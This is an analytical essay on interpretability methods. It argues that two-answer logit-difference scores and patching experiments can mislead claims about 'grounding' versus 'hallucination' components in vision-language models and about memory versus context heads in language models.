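### Why the "grounding" group changed sides

Liu and colleagues then measured both groups on 400 questions. In all five models, the grounding components favoured the correct answer when the model was right and the wrong answer when it hallucinated. The table gives the average effect of restoring a single component, with positive values favouring the correct answer.

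| Model (grounding / hallucination components) | Grounding, correct answers | Grounding, hallucinations | Hallucination group, correct answers | Hallucination group, hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (14 / 12) | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B (18 / 30) | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (11 / 20) | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B (21 / 6) | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
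| InternVL3-14B (29 / 16) | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

They call this a polarity flip and conclude that the model fails because its non-visual expectations influence the grounding components themselves, not because visual evidence is missing or weak.

A simpler reading, which Liu and colleagues do not discuss, can be inferred from their definitions. In a hallucination, by definition, the clean run prefers the wrong answer. Suppose the noised run scores +0.5 and the clean run −2.0. Restoring the whole clean run must then change the score by −2.5, so the components must together push toward the wrong answer. On a question the model gets right, the clean run might score +3.0, and the same restoration from +0.5 would change the score by +2.5. A model with one set of components that pass on its interpretation of the picture, right or wrong, would therefore show positive effects when it is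 right and negative effects when it is wrong.

Their figures can be rescored by whether each effect favours the answer the model gave, instead of the correct answer. This changes nothing on correct answers and reverses every sign on hallucinations. The grounding group's averages on hallucinations become +1.08, +0.31, +0.07, +0.31 and +0.28, so the sign flip disappears in all five models. On average, the components push toward the model's own answer in both cases, between 37 and 68% as strongly on hallucinations as on correct answers.

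Some of the reversal may have been guaranteed, because the total effect on a hallucination must be negative if the noised run is neutral or favours the correct answer. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show whether this condition holds, since a model that always says "no" also scores 50% on balanced questions. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that, in an earlier LLaVA model, noising the image reduced the share of "yes" answers from 39.2 to 28.2% on one set of such questions and from 54.0 to 41.3% on another. If the noised runs of Liu and colleagues also leaned toward "no", which is the correct answer about an absent object, the total effect on every false "yes" was negative. The total effect on a missed object may not be negative, since the noised run might favour "no" even more strongly than the clean one.

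The second stage's finding that components in the grounding group had higher effects on correct answers than on hallucinations also follows from the selection rule, which chose them for that difference. Using a separate sample of questions helps rule out a fluke of the first sample, but any real difference used to choose the components should reappear.

However, neither guarantee determines the average for an individual group. The grounding components could have averaged +1.5 on correct answers and +0.5 on hallucinations, with other components contributing more strongly in the opposite direction. A two-pathway explanation predicts this result, because it holds that the right answer is present but outweighed. The experiment did not produce it, so the part of the reversal that the design did not force counts against the idea of a grounding pathway that still supports the right answer but is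 outweighed.

The hallucination group's name also fits it poorly. When the models hallucinated, restoring the group's components pushed slightly toward the correct answer in four of the five models, though the push was almost zero in Qwen3-VL. In the fifth, InternVL3-8B, it pushed toward the wrong answer on average. The group favoured the wrong answer mainly when the model was right.

The sign rule can produce this mismatch. A component that changes the score by −1.0 whenever the model hallucinates, and has no effect otherwise, behaves as a hallucination component should. But its average effect is 0 on correct answers and −1.0 on hallucinations, so d is positive and the component goes in the grounding group.

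Normalising can change which group a component falls into. If the researcher divides each effect by the total effect on the same question, say −2.5 on hallucinations, the component's share becomes +0.4 and d turns negative, which puts it in the hallucination group. But a component also gets a negative d if it opposes the correct answer when the model is right and does little when the model is wrong. The averages in the table suggest that the hallucination groups consist mostly of components of this second kind.

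### Redundancy and a check without patching

Liu and colleagues tested for joint action by restoring all of a group's components at once. They divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects. A ratio of 1 would mean that the components' effects add up, and a lower ratio would mean that they overlap. Across both groups, both outcomes and all five models, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 and averaged 0.32, which they interpret as strong redundancy.

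Positive and negative effects that cancel would also give low ratios. If two independent components have effects of +2.0 and −1.0, their joint effect is 1.0 and the sizes of their effects add up to 3.0, so the ratio is 0.33 without any redundancy. Both groups contained positive and negative effects. Between 61 and 83% of the grounding group's individual effects were positive on correct answers, and in the hallucination group the share was often near half.

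Chains of components also lower the ratio. The clean output of a late MLP block already includes the results of earlier layers, so adding up the individual effects counts some of the same influence twice. We would expect these ratios from redundant copies, but also from groups with considerable internal disagreement.

The researchers also checked the labels with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer. This shows how much each layer changes the logit difference, without any noise or patching. In four of the five models, grounding layers shifted the logit difference toward the correct answer when the model was right and away from it when the model hallucinated, and hallucination layers differed from them in the expected direction. The exception was Llama-3.2-Vision, where the two groups of layers did not differ significantly on hallucinations.

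This is useful but not fully independent support for the claim that the two groups behave differently. It uses the same two answers and the same division by outcome, and a run that ends with the wrong answer must contain layers that lower the score. The groups' names are again puzzling, because on hallucinations, layers in the hallucination group pushed toward the correct answer in all five models, by an average of 0.05 to 0.46 per layer. With 200 questions per model, these averages are based on about 30 errors at most.

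### What happened when the researchers weakened each group

The best evidence for the sorting comes from an intervention that was not used to do it. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models while the models answered questions. They chose the factor that worked best for each model on 100 questions and reported results for a separate 400. False "yes" answers fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

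Halving all 30 of LLaVA's hallucination components lowered its accuracy by nine points, so the researchers added a step and halved only the ten with the strongest d, which reduced false "yes" answers from 5.0% to 3.0%. Halving only the strongest three or five raised the rate to 6.5%, which is odd if the strongest components drive hallucination most.

Scaling the same number of randomly chosen components by the same factor did not reproduce the repair. It raised the rate of false "yes" answers in the three models tested, by 0.7, 1.1 and 7.2 points averaged over five draws. So the sign of d predicted the direction of a change on new questions and under a new intervention. There would be no reason to expect this if the components had nothing in common except the group they happened to be sorted into.

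What they have in common may be less specific than hallucination. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, and when total accuracy barely moves, a fall in false "yes" answers must come with a rise in missed objects. The share of missed objects follows from the other figures:

missed objects = 2 × (100 − accuracy) − false "yes" answers

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | False "yes", before → after | Missed objects, before → after (calculated) |
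|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2 → 87.2 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 88.5 → 88.5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 84.8 → 84.6 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.4 → 86.4 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 → 87.8 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 15.4 |

All values are percentages. The last column assumes that the test questions were balanced, as POPE's are. One reported figure supports this assumption. Liu and colleagues report a recall of 0.92 for InternVL3-8B before any intervention, meaning the model detected 92% of the objects present, which matches a miss rate of 7.6%.

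In every model, missed objects rose at least as much as false "yes" answers fell. Llama-3.2-Vision had the most impressive repair, avoiding 14 false reports per 100 absent objects, but it also missed about 14 more objects per 100 present. The scaled components evidently influence how readily the models say "yes", but the results do not show that they make the models better at telling present objects from absent ones.

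The researchers recognised this failure in a competing method. When they steered InternVL3-8B by adding a learned direction to its activations, the strongest setting reduced recall from 0.92 to 0.73, and they described this drop as an over-correction toward "no". By the calculation above, their own scaling reduced that model's recall to about 0.78.

Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in decoding methods that seemed to reduce hallucination on POPE. These methods mostly shifted answers toward "yes", which helps when a model says "no" too often. Instructing the model to answer "yes" where possible, or changing close calls to "yes", produced comparable gains.

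Their work suggests a control for the image study. The researchers could raise the unmodified model's threshold for saying "yes" until it gave as few false "yes" answers as it did under scaling, then compare how many objects it missed in each case. If it missed fewer under scaling, the hallucination group would be doing something more specific than encouraging "yes" answers.

Setting the grounding group's components to zero, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 50 or 51% in all five models, so the models cannot do the task without them. Liu and colleagues call the results of the two interventions a double dissociation, meaning that removing each group has its own characteristic effect. Without the grounding group, most models answered "no" to everything, while InternVL3-8B guessed at random. Liu and colleagues argue from this difference that the groups do not merely share a bias toward "yes".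 The argument works for the grounding group but doesn't exclude such a bias in the hallucination group, whose suppression moved all five models toward "no".

The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the grounding components to zero but only halves the hallucination components. Halving the grounding components left accuracy within two points of the baseline in every model. In InternVL3-14B, it cut false "yes" answers from 20% to 8% and raised accuracy from 87% to 89%. That cut is proportionally larger than the one from halving the hallucination components in the same model, although it rests on about 50 absent-object questions. No control set randomly chosen components to zero. The grounding groups contain 11 to 29 of the 56 to 96 attention layers and MLP blocks in these models, and removing that many at random might also ruin performance.

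The researchers applied the same circuits and factors, without further tuning, to other questions. The repair also worked on easier versions of POPE, except where false "yes" answers were already rare. On the AMBER benchmark, false "yes" answers about the existence of objects fell by 10 to 42% in four models, and those about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47% in three. Answers about attributes such as colour improved substantially only in Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B, by 23 and 17%.

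The correct answer to every AMBER question in these tests was "no", so a general shift toward "no" would look like a pure improvement. Such a shift does not easily explain the uneven results, which give some support to the idea that attribute errors have a partly different cause. But the number of answers that change also depends on how close the model already was to saying "no", which could differ between question types.

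### What a third answer would add

With a third answer, a component that had one number gets two, and components that looked alike can come apart. Suppose that three components each contribute −2 to the score for "Apple" minus "Google", but do so in different ways:

| Component | Effect on logits | "Apple" − "Google" | "Apple" − "Microsoft" | "Apple" − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | "Google" +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
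| K | "Google" +2, "Microsoft" +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| L | "Apple" −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Component J might copy a name from the prompt, K might raise company names other than "Apple", and L lowers only "Apple". The two-answer score puts all three in one group. Adding "Microsoft" as a third answer separates J from K and L, but K and L differ only when the researcher also includes a word that is not a company.

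To get this information, the researcher has to keep the differences separate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, with the possible answers 1, 2 and 3, and scores the correct count against the average of the other two. This score includes a third answer but is still a single number, so it still sorts components into only two groups. The study also uses a second score, which compares the correct answer with the one the model gave.

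Looking at each answer separately can distinguish raising one answer from lowering another. Oskin did this with a hundred pairs of text positions per model, where both positions in a pair followed the same four tokens but led the model to different confident predictions. The losing token still received a positive net push in at least 95% of pairs, and lost because the winner's push was stronger by a median of three to five logits. Oskin found no components that specifically suppressed the losing token. One answer outweighing another therefore seems to be common in ordinary predictions, so finding it behind an error would not distinguish that error from them.

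The probability of the right answer is another alternative, but Zhang and Nanda argue that it can miss components with a negative effect. If the corrupted run already gives the right answer a probability near zero, a harmful patch can barely lower it further.

A researcher can also compare the whole output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)]

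where p(t) is the probability of token t in the clean run, q(t) is its probability after patching, and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. KL divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. Because it is never negative, it has no sides and cannot sort components into two groups. It shows how much a component matters to the output as a whole, including effects that a two-answer score cancels. The drawback, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also registers many changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

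*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy and the logit difference together, and ideally a divergence over the full output. In two of its experiments, removing a circuit narrowed the gap between the answers and left the top answer essentially unchanged, so accuracy alone would have missed the effect. But a better score doesn't solve every problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that scores sometimes rank the worse of two circuits higher, and that this happens about equally often with KL divergence, logit differences and probability differences. It attributes these misrankings to replacing activations outside the circuit, which changes the conditions in which the circuit works.

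For yes/no questions about pictures, a third token would probably add little. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model assigns 8.8% to "yes" and 91.2% to "no", which leaves nothing for any other word. The choice of tokens still matters because a model can express "yes" with more than one token, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* argues that the method of reading off the answer affects the result.

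It would be more useful to score the questions about present and absent objects separately, by how far each component pushes toward "yes". A component that pushes toward "yes" whatever the picture contains would have a positive effect on both kinds of question, while one that detects the object would have a positive effect when the object is present and a zero or negative effect when it is absent. Liu and colleagues' score combines the two kinds, because "correct minus incorrect" means "yes" minus "no" on half of POPE's questions and "no" minus "yes" on the rest. Since POPE already contains both kinds, their patching runs could be rescored this way without new data.

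## Whether components keep their role when the input changes

A two-answer score sorts components by which answer they promote on the particular prompts tested. Calling the components that promote one answer a pathway adds the claim that they belong together for some reason other than their scores. A researcher can check that claim in three ways.

A pathway should keep the same components when the input changes. If ten heads copy "Google" from the prompt, the same heads should copy "Microsoft" when the prompt names Microsoft, and they should still copy the name when someone rewords the sentence. The components should also share a computation, either by doing the same thing with the same kind of information or by carrying out successive steps of one process. Weakening the pathway should weaken what it computes and leave the other pathway's result mostly unchanged.

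These standards apply only within a stated range of inputs. Heads that recall only geographical facts can form a pathway for geography, as long as nobody describes them as the model's memory in general. Meeting one standard also doesn't guarantee meeting another. Two heads may favour the same answer on every prompt for unrelated reasons, and a head that does the same thing on every prompt may favour the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others.

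Prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training make a good test case because researchers can describe the two candidate computations, recalling the fact and copying from the prompt, before looking inside the network. Several groups have studied such prompts since 2023, and others have retested their results.

### One head for capital cities

Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts by pairing each country with other countries' capitals, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital on 26% of them and the true one on 43%. To find the heads responsible, the researchers used head attribution, which is logit attribution applied to one head at a time, on 200 prompts in batches of five. Every head's role varied between batches, but a few heads pushed consistently toward one answer. The researchers picked one "memory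 head" and one "in-context head" from these.

They then multiplied each head's value vectors, which carry the information a head passes on, by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% and cut the share of true ones from 43% to 4%. Other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised true capitals only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised false capitals by 12 points but lowered true ones by about 20, so more answers were neither.

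Multiplying a head's output by a negative number does more than switch the head off. If the head normally adds 2.0 to the score for "Warsaw" minus "London", multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4, so it now opposes the true answer. The experiment shows that the head has enough influence to settle the answer, but not whether its ordinary contribution does. It therefore doesn't establish that this one head is a very small pathway.

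Yu and colleagues conclude that the head promotes knowledge of one domain rather than true answers in general. They decomposed its weights and found that many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical. They also tried the same heads and multipliers on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects paired with false alternatives. There the interventions made both the true and the false answers rarer, and more of the model's outputs were neither. A second memory head had similar effects on the capitals, but its weights had no clear theme, so the two heads may not compute the same thing.

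### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues extended the idea from single heads to two groups of heads. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they called the 5% with the highest gradient scores for the memory answer memory heads, and the 5% with the highest scores for the context answer context heads. They suggested that the two kinds may be "mutually exclusive" when memory and context conflict.

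Their best evidence for two computations came from blocking the last position in the prompt from attending to (reading from) chosen earlier words, rather than from sorting heads. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital in the middle and late layers made the true answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The true and false answers therefore drew on different words.

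In the same experiment, the researchers added a true statement to the prompt, so that it named both the right and the wrong capital. GPT-2 XL then gave the right one 97.6% of the time, but blocking attention suggested that it now copied the answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name. A score that compares the two answers would group together components that favour the true answer on both kinds of prompt, even though the model seems to have switched from recalling to copying.

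To test manipulability, Jin and colleagues scored heads by path patching on capital cities and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. Removing heads that worked against memory raised the average share of memory answers in eight models from 49.7 to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the context raised the share of context answers from 50.3 to 88.8%. Yu and colleagues had managed a large shift in only one direction. The heads chosen on capitals also affected other questions:

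| Questions | GPT-2 XL: answers from memory, before → after | LLaMA2-7B: answers from memory, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2 → 97.9 | 46.3 → 98.1 |
| Official languages | 42.2 → 74.4 | 18.8 → 73.7 |
| Countries | 37.2 → 50.9 | 52.9 → 76.9 |
| Continents | 41.5 → 53.1 | 30.9 → 90.5 |

The transfer is real, though in GPT-2 XL it shrinks to 12 to 14 percentage points on countries and continents. Jin and colleagues infer that their heads are universal, but their evidence covers only answers that are capitals, languages, countries or continents. The head that Yu and colleagues studied had also worked on geography before failing elsewhere. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may have other functions.

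### Copying and its suppression

Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts from CounterFact, in GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia-6.9B. Their method, logit inspection, uses the same arithmetic as head attribution. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the false word. Two heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, favoured the true word and supplied about 70% of the total contribution towards it.

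The attention patterns complicate the picture, based on the score alone, of a copying group competing with a recalling group. In a prompt that begins "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", the heads that copy "Google" attended to it, as they must, but L10H7 and L11H10 also attended mainly to "Google". They lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the network, and contributed less to "Apple" than the average for their layers. They favour "Apple" only because the score compares the two answers, so it rises when the logit for "Google" falls.

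Ortu and colleagues tested the heads' influence by scaling their attention. In GPT-2 small, they multiplied the attention from the last position to the false word by 5 in these two heads only, and the share of prompts on which the true answer beat the false one rose from 4% to 50%. Scaling the attention of three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small cut it from 4.13% to 0.65%.

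So researchers can manipulate these heads, but the results don't show what the heads compute. They might suppress answers that the model represents as false, or they might suppress the copying of any word that has already appeared, whether or not it is correct. Earlier work on GPT-2 small by McDougall and others described both heads as suppressing copying.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* separates these explanations by replacing the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt says that Apple developed the iPhone and then asks for the developer. Correct answers fell steadily as the multiplier on the heads rose, whereas strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should do little harm here. GPT-2 small was right less than 90% of the time at a multiplier of 5 and less than 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The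 heads therefore suppress copying in general, not just copying of falsehoods.

Once the brake is on, the model may reach the true answer on many prompts by copying it from a different place, the subject. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject already contains the true answer. Dotsinski and Thakur's examples of such subjects include "Microsoft Office 2007" and "Honda Aviator". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither word.

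Pythia-6.9B relied less on this help. When the subject did not contain the answer, strengthening the model's heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. So at least the larger model does some recall, but the heads that stand out on the score do not do it.

In GPT-2 small, the opposed heads are better described as copying a word and suppressing that copying than as context and memory. Suppression meets some of the standards for a pathway, since it has a recognisable computation and researchers can strengthen it. But it is not a second route to the answer, because it reads the same word as the copying heads and could not produce "Apple" by itself. A faithful account needs at least three parts here, since recall supplies the right word on some prompts, copying supplies the wrong one, and suppression determines how strongly copying affects the answer.

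Dotsinski and Thakur also found a fault in the prompts. Ortu and colleagues said they had kept only facts that the model completes correctly without a false statement in the prompt. But without one, GPT-2 small ranked the true word first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on 9,137. So for nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the false statement did not displace a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given.

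The replication rebuilt the sets to include only facts the model gets right, and the main pattern held. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 304 of 6,098 prompts, and on 2,722 after attention scaling. But the new filter also dropped prompts on which the model gave neither word. This makes the comparison cleaner and guarantees that every remaining prompt has one of two outcomes before any intervention.

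### Heads that reverse

The studies discussed so far used one short false statement. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, varied how strongly the prompt supports the falsehood. They asked Gemma-2b, a small open model with 26 layers, about capital cities. The model gave the true capital 94.1% of the time with no false context, 15.1% with a single false sentence (a "substitution" conflict), and 1.1% with a whole paragraph of persuasive false evidence (a "coherent" conflict).

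They then set the output of an attention layer, an MLP block or both to zero, and measured the change in the probability of the true capital. With no false context, removing almost anything lowered it. Under coherent conflict, removing almost anything raised it. Under substitution, some removals raised it and others lowered it. Removal raised the probability in all three conditions for only six attention layers and one MLP block, and for no whole layer (attention and MLP together).

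Part of this reversal follows from the choice of score. Most damage to the network lowers the true capital's probability when it is high, and can only raise it when it is close to zero. A component might therefore do the same thing in all three conditions and still have effects of opposite sign, so the layer counts are weak evidence that individual components change roles. A logit difference would have helped, since it has no ceiling or floor.

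Li and colleagues' results for individual heads are more informative because they track both answers. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the false capital's probability under substitution, and the effect of removing the same heads under coherent conflict. A positive value means removing the head made the answer more likely.

| Head (layer, number) | False capital: substitution → coherent | True capital: substitution → coherent |
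|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | +0.18 → +0.04 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| (15, 6) | +0.16 → +0.08 | −0.04 → −0.04 |
| (9, 3) | +0.13 → −0.17 | −0.08 → +0.09 |
| (13, 5) | +0.11 → −0.13 | −0.03 → +0.07 |

Two of the four heads kept their sign and two reversed. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context's answer. Under Jin and colleagues' naming, they would be memory heads because they suppress the context's answer in the ordinary run, but the choice of name doesn't change which heads reversed.

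Some weakening was predictable, because the researchers chose these heads for having the largest effects in one condition, and extreme values tend to shrink on a second measurement. But a change from +0.13 to −0.17 is more than shrinkage. The ceiling doesn't fully explain it either, because heads (8, 0) and (15, 6) still raised the false capital's probability under coherent conflict. In the two heads that reversed, the average probabilities of the two capitals moved in opposite directions, so a logit difference would very probably have changed sign too. General damage to the network remains a possible cause under coherent conflict, where the false capital was far ahead and both removals pulled the two answers closer together, but it does not explain why removing the same heads favored the false capital under substitution.

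Li and colleagues next removed several heads at once under coherent conflict, choosing heads that each raised the true capital's probability when removed alone. The probability was 0.03 with no intervention, 0.12 with the best head removed, 0.24 with the best three removed, and only 0.14 with the best ten removed. If the ten belonged to one pathway that opposed the true answer, removing more of them should not have lost almost half of the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

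They call this phenomenon the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", where parametric memory is what the model learned in training. They mean that one head serves both memory and context, and its role depends on its input. "Superposition" more commonly has an older meaning, representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Packing features together this way would give a head more than one role, but a head can also have two roles when dimensions aren't scarce.

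Li and colleagues obtained these results by knocking out components, without a corrupted prompt. The reversals are therefore evidence against fixed memory and context heads, however those heads are identified, but they do not show that patching between two prompts creates spurious roles. A patching study limited to substitution prompts would presumably have found the substitution results accurately, and its only error would have been applying them to other conflicts.

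Li and colleagues' proposed fix, Just Run Twice (JuICE), also depends on some heads being stable. It tests heads on four examples that cover the different kinds of conflict and keeps only those whose scaling doesn't hurt the desired answer in any example. It then runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, and a second time with scaled copies of the saved outputs added. The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changes to early heads cannot distort them.

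The researchers chose the heads using only capital cities, then tested them on six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and book authors. Gemma-2b's average accuracy rose from 11.3 to 75.3% under substitution and from 0.2 to 73.4% under coherent conflict, and stayed at about 79% without a conflict. A version that ran the model only once reached 59.4 and 52.7% under the two kinds of conflict, respectively. So at least in this model, some heads have a consistent effect on the balance between memory and context. Ranking heads on only one kind of conflict would have mixed them with heads whose effect reverses under the other.

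Li and colleagues also tested the pruning method of Jin and colleagues. With heads chosen on capitals, it raised Gemma-2b's accuracy under coherent conflict to 88.1% on capitals and 82.7% on official languages, but to only 30.6% on company headquarters, and it brought no improvement on book authors. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the narrow range of Jin and colleagues' own tests would lead one to expect this pattern.

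### Other models, topics and wordings

Dotsinski and Thakur tried the procedure of Ortu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Pythia-6.9B and about the same size. They found one head that strongly favoured the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off that one head raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%, and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word had a similarly small effect. The researchers leave open whether the mechanism is less concentrated in Llama or logit inspection fails to detect the heads responsible. They also note that the last layer alone accounts for about half of each word's logit.

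Changing the prompt mattered at least as much as changing the heads. For GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced the opening word "Redefine" in one test and, in another, replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The table gives the true answer's share of the responses that were one of the two words.

| Form of the prompt | True answer, unmodified model | True answer, attention scaled by 5 in L10H7 and L11H10 |
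|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Rephrasing the prompt as a question raised the true answer's share about as much as scaling two heads did. This is probably because the original prompt, unlike the question, repeats a sentence word for word up to the last word, which encourages copying. The 94.0% overstates the combined effect because it excludes 1,403 of the 4,329 question prompts, on which the model gave neither word after scaling. Counting those, the true answer's share is about 64%.

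*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* varied the sentence structure. GPT-2 small gave fewer true answers when the two sentences had the same structure than when their structures differed. Scaling the attention of selected heads by 5 increased the number of true answers in all nine combinations tested, from 412 to 5,032 in 10,000 for the original form and from 2,186 to 7,651 for one of the mixed forms. Scaling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have this effect at moderate multipliers. When the researchers changed the opening words, the main heads in GPT-2 small also continued to favor the same answer, though their strength varied. These heads suppress copying and are a good example of stable pathway membership.

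The topic had a larger effect. Dotsinski and Thakur sorted the prompts by subject and found that cars and computers made up more than half. Almost all the prompts in those two subjects ask which company makes a product whose name starts with the company's name. Scaling the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones only for cars, computers and telecommunications. In other subjects, the model usually still gave the false answer, and slightly different heads contributed most. The effect was even weaker on a second collection of facts, but the researchers treat that result as tentative because only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

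*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* examined how individual heads behave across subject categories. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the most influential heads varied in strength but never in direction. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had strong effects in one category and almost none in others, and the effects of two heads changed direction. One of them, L24H5, favoured the false word when the answers were places and the true word when they were languages. Its effect over the whole set averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the average alone would make it look irrelevant.

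L24H5 may not have changed what it does. Nearly all the words decoded from its weights relate to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. A head that adds 1 to the logit of "English" whenever the word comes up would score as a memory head when "English" is the true answer and "French" the false one, and as a context head when the two are swapped. Its average score over a balanced set of prompts would be 0, even though it did the same thing on all of them. This explanation would need testing on prompts that swap the true and false answers within one category, but it fits the finding that the category of the answer mattered far more than the category of the subject.

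*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) retested the behavioural results of Yu and colleagues on 31 models from four families, with six kinds of fact. Larger models relied more on memory, as Yu and colleagues had found, and the rank correlation between model size and the share of memory answers was 0.53. The earlier finding that models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned countries held in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

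The wording of the question could reverse all of these results. When asked "What is the capital of" some country after a false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the true answer. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" after the same false statement, it gave the true answer 95% of the time. Swings of 80 points or more occurred in Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, while the GPT-2 models' results changed by at most 16 points. Inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated prose on plant cells between the statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 39 points in some other models.

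Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. This limits the common two-pathway explanation that the copying pathway is simply stronger, since it may be stronger for one question template and weaker for another. The result does not show how many pathways there are, because wording could change how strongly each of two fixed pathways acts. The study did not retest individual heads. It used the logit lens, which showed only that the two answers separate clearly in the second half of the network in every family.

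The same study also tested the models' recall without a false statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, the false author has not overridden a recall pathway, so a two-pathway explanation of the error would be wrong. The models may still have some trace of the fact, since they rank the true author above a random wrong one at least half the time when neither appears in the prompt.

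### Two computations without two fixed sets of heads

A defender of two-pathway explanations can accept that heads switch pathways when the input changes. They could argue that the explanation depends only on the model retrieving one answer, copying another, and outputting the stronger result. Heads perform these computations, and a head that does some of each can belong to whichever pathway is more active on the prompt.

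Li and colleagues provide a worked example. They describe a transformer with two layers and one head in each, which solves two tasks perfectly. In one, it recalls the fact that goes with a subject. In the other, it finds the earlier occurrence of a trigger word and copies the word that came after it. The head in the second layer does both. Given a prompt that sets the tasks against each other, the model outputs the recalled fact if

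e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

and otherwise the copied word. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly the head writes the copied word and the recalled fact. Let C₃ and C₄ both be 1. With C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1, copying wins by 7.4 to 2.7. If another prompt raises C₂ to 3, recall wins by 20.1 to 7.4. The head's weights could hold both operations throughout, and only the balance of attention has changed.

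Sorting heads by side would fail badly in this model because the same head belongs on both sides. This may also explain why removing ten heads can do worse than removing three. If the researcher removes the first-layer head, the second-layer head can no longer find the word to copy and starts recalling instead. If the researcher then removes the second head because it looked like a context head in the intact model, the model loses the recall that the researcher wanted to strengthen. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of the model. This makes such heads plausible in real models, but it doesn't show that head (9, 3) in Gemma-2b is one.

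The reply keeps the idea of competition but makes it harder to test. With a list of heads, a researcher can predict which interventions will work. If the computations may sit anywhere, the claim could fit any error, because whatever favoured the wrong answer can always count as the second computation. To avoid this, a researcher has to say in advance what information each computation uses and what it does with it, and then look for cases in which the prediction could fail.

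Minimal pairs are well suited to this, provided that there is more than one of them. Take the prompt in which the capital of Poland is London. Changing Poland to France throughout alters the fact to recall and leaves the word to copy alone. Changing London to Oslo does the reverse. The researcher can patch a head's output from each variant into the original run and record the logits of all four cities separately. In an idealised case, the kinds of head discussed so far would then look different:

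| What the head does | Output patched from "France … London" | Output patched from "Poland … Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | Warsaw falls, Paris rises | No change |
| Copies | No change | London falls, Oslo rises |
| Suppresses copying | No change | London rises, Oslo falls |
| Recalls and copies | Warsaw falls, Paris rises | London falls, Oslo rises |

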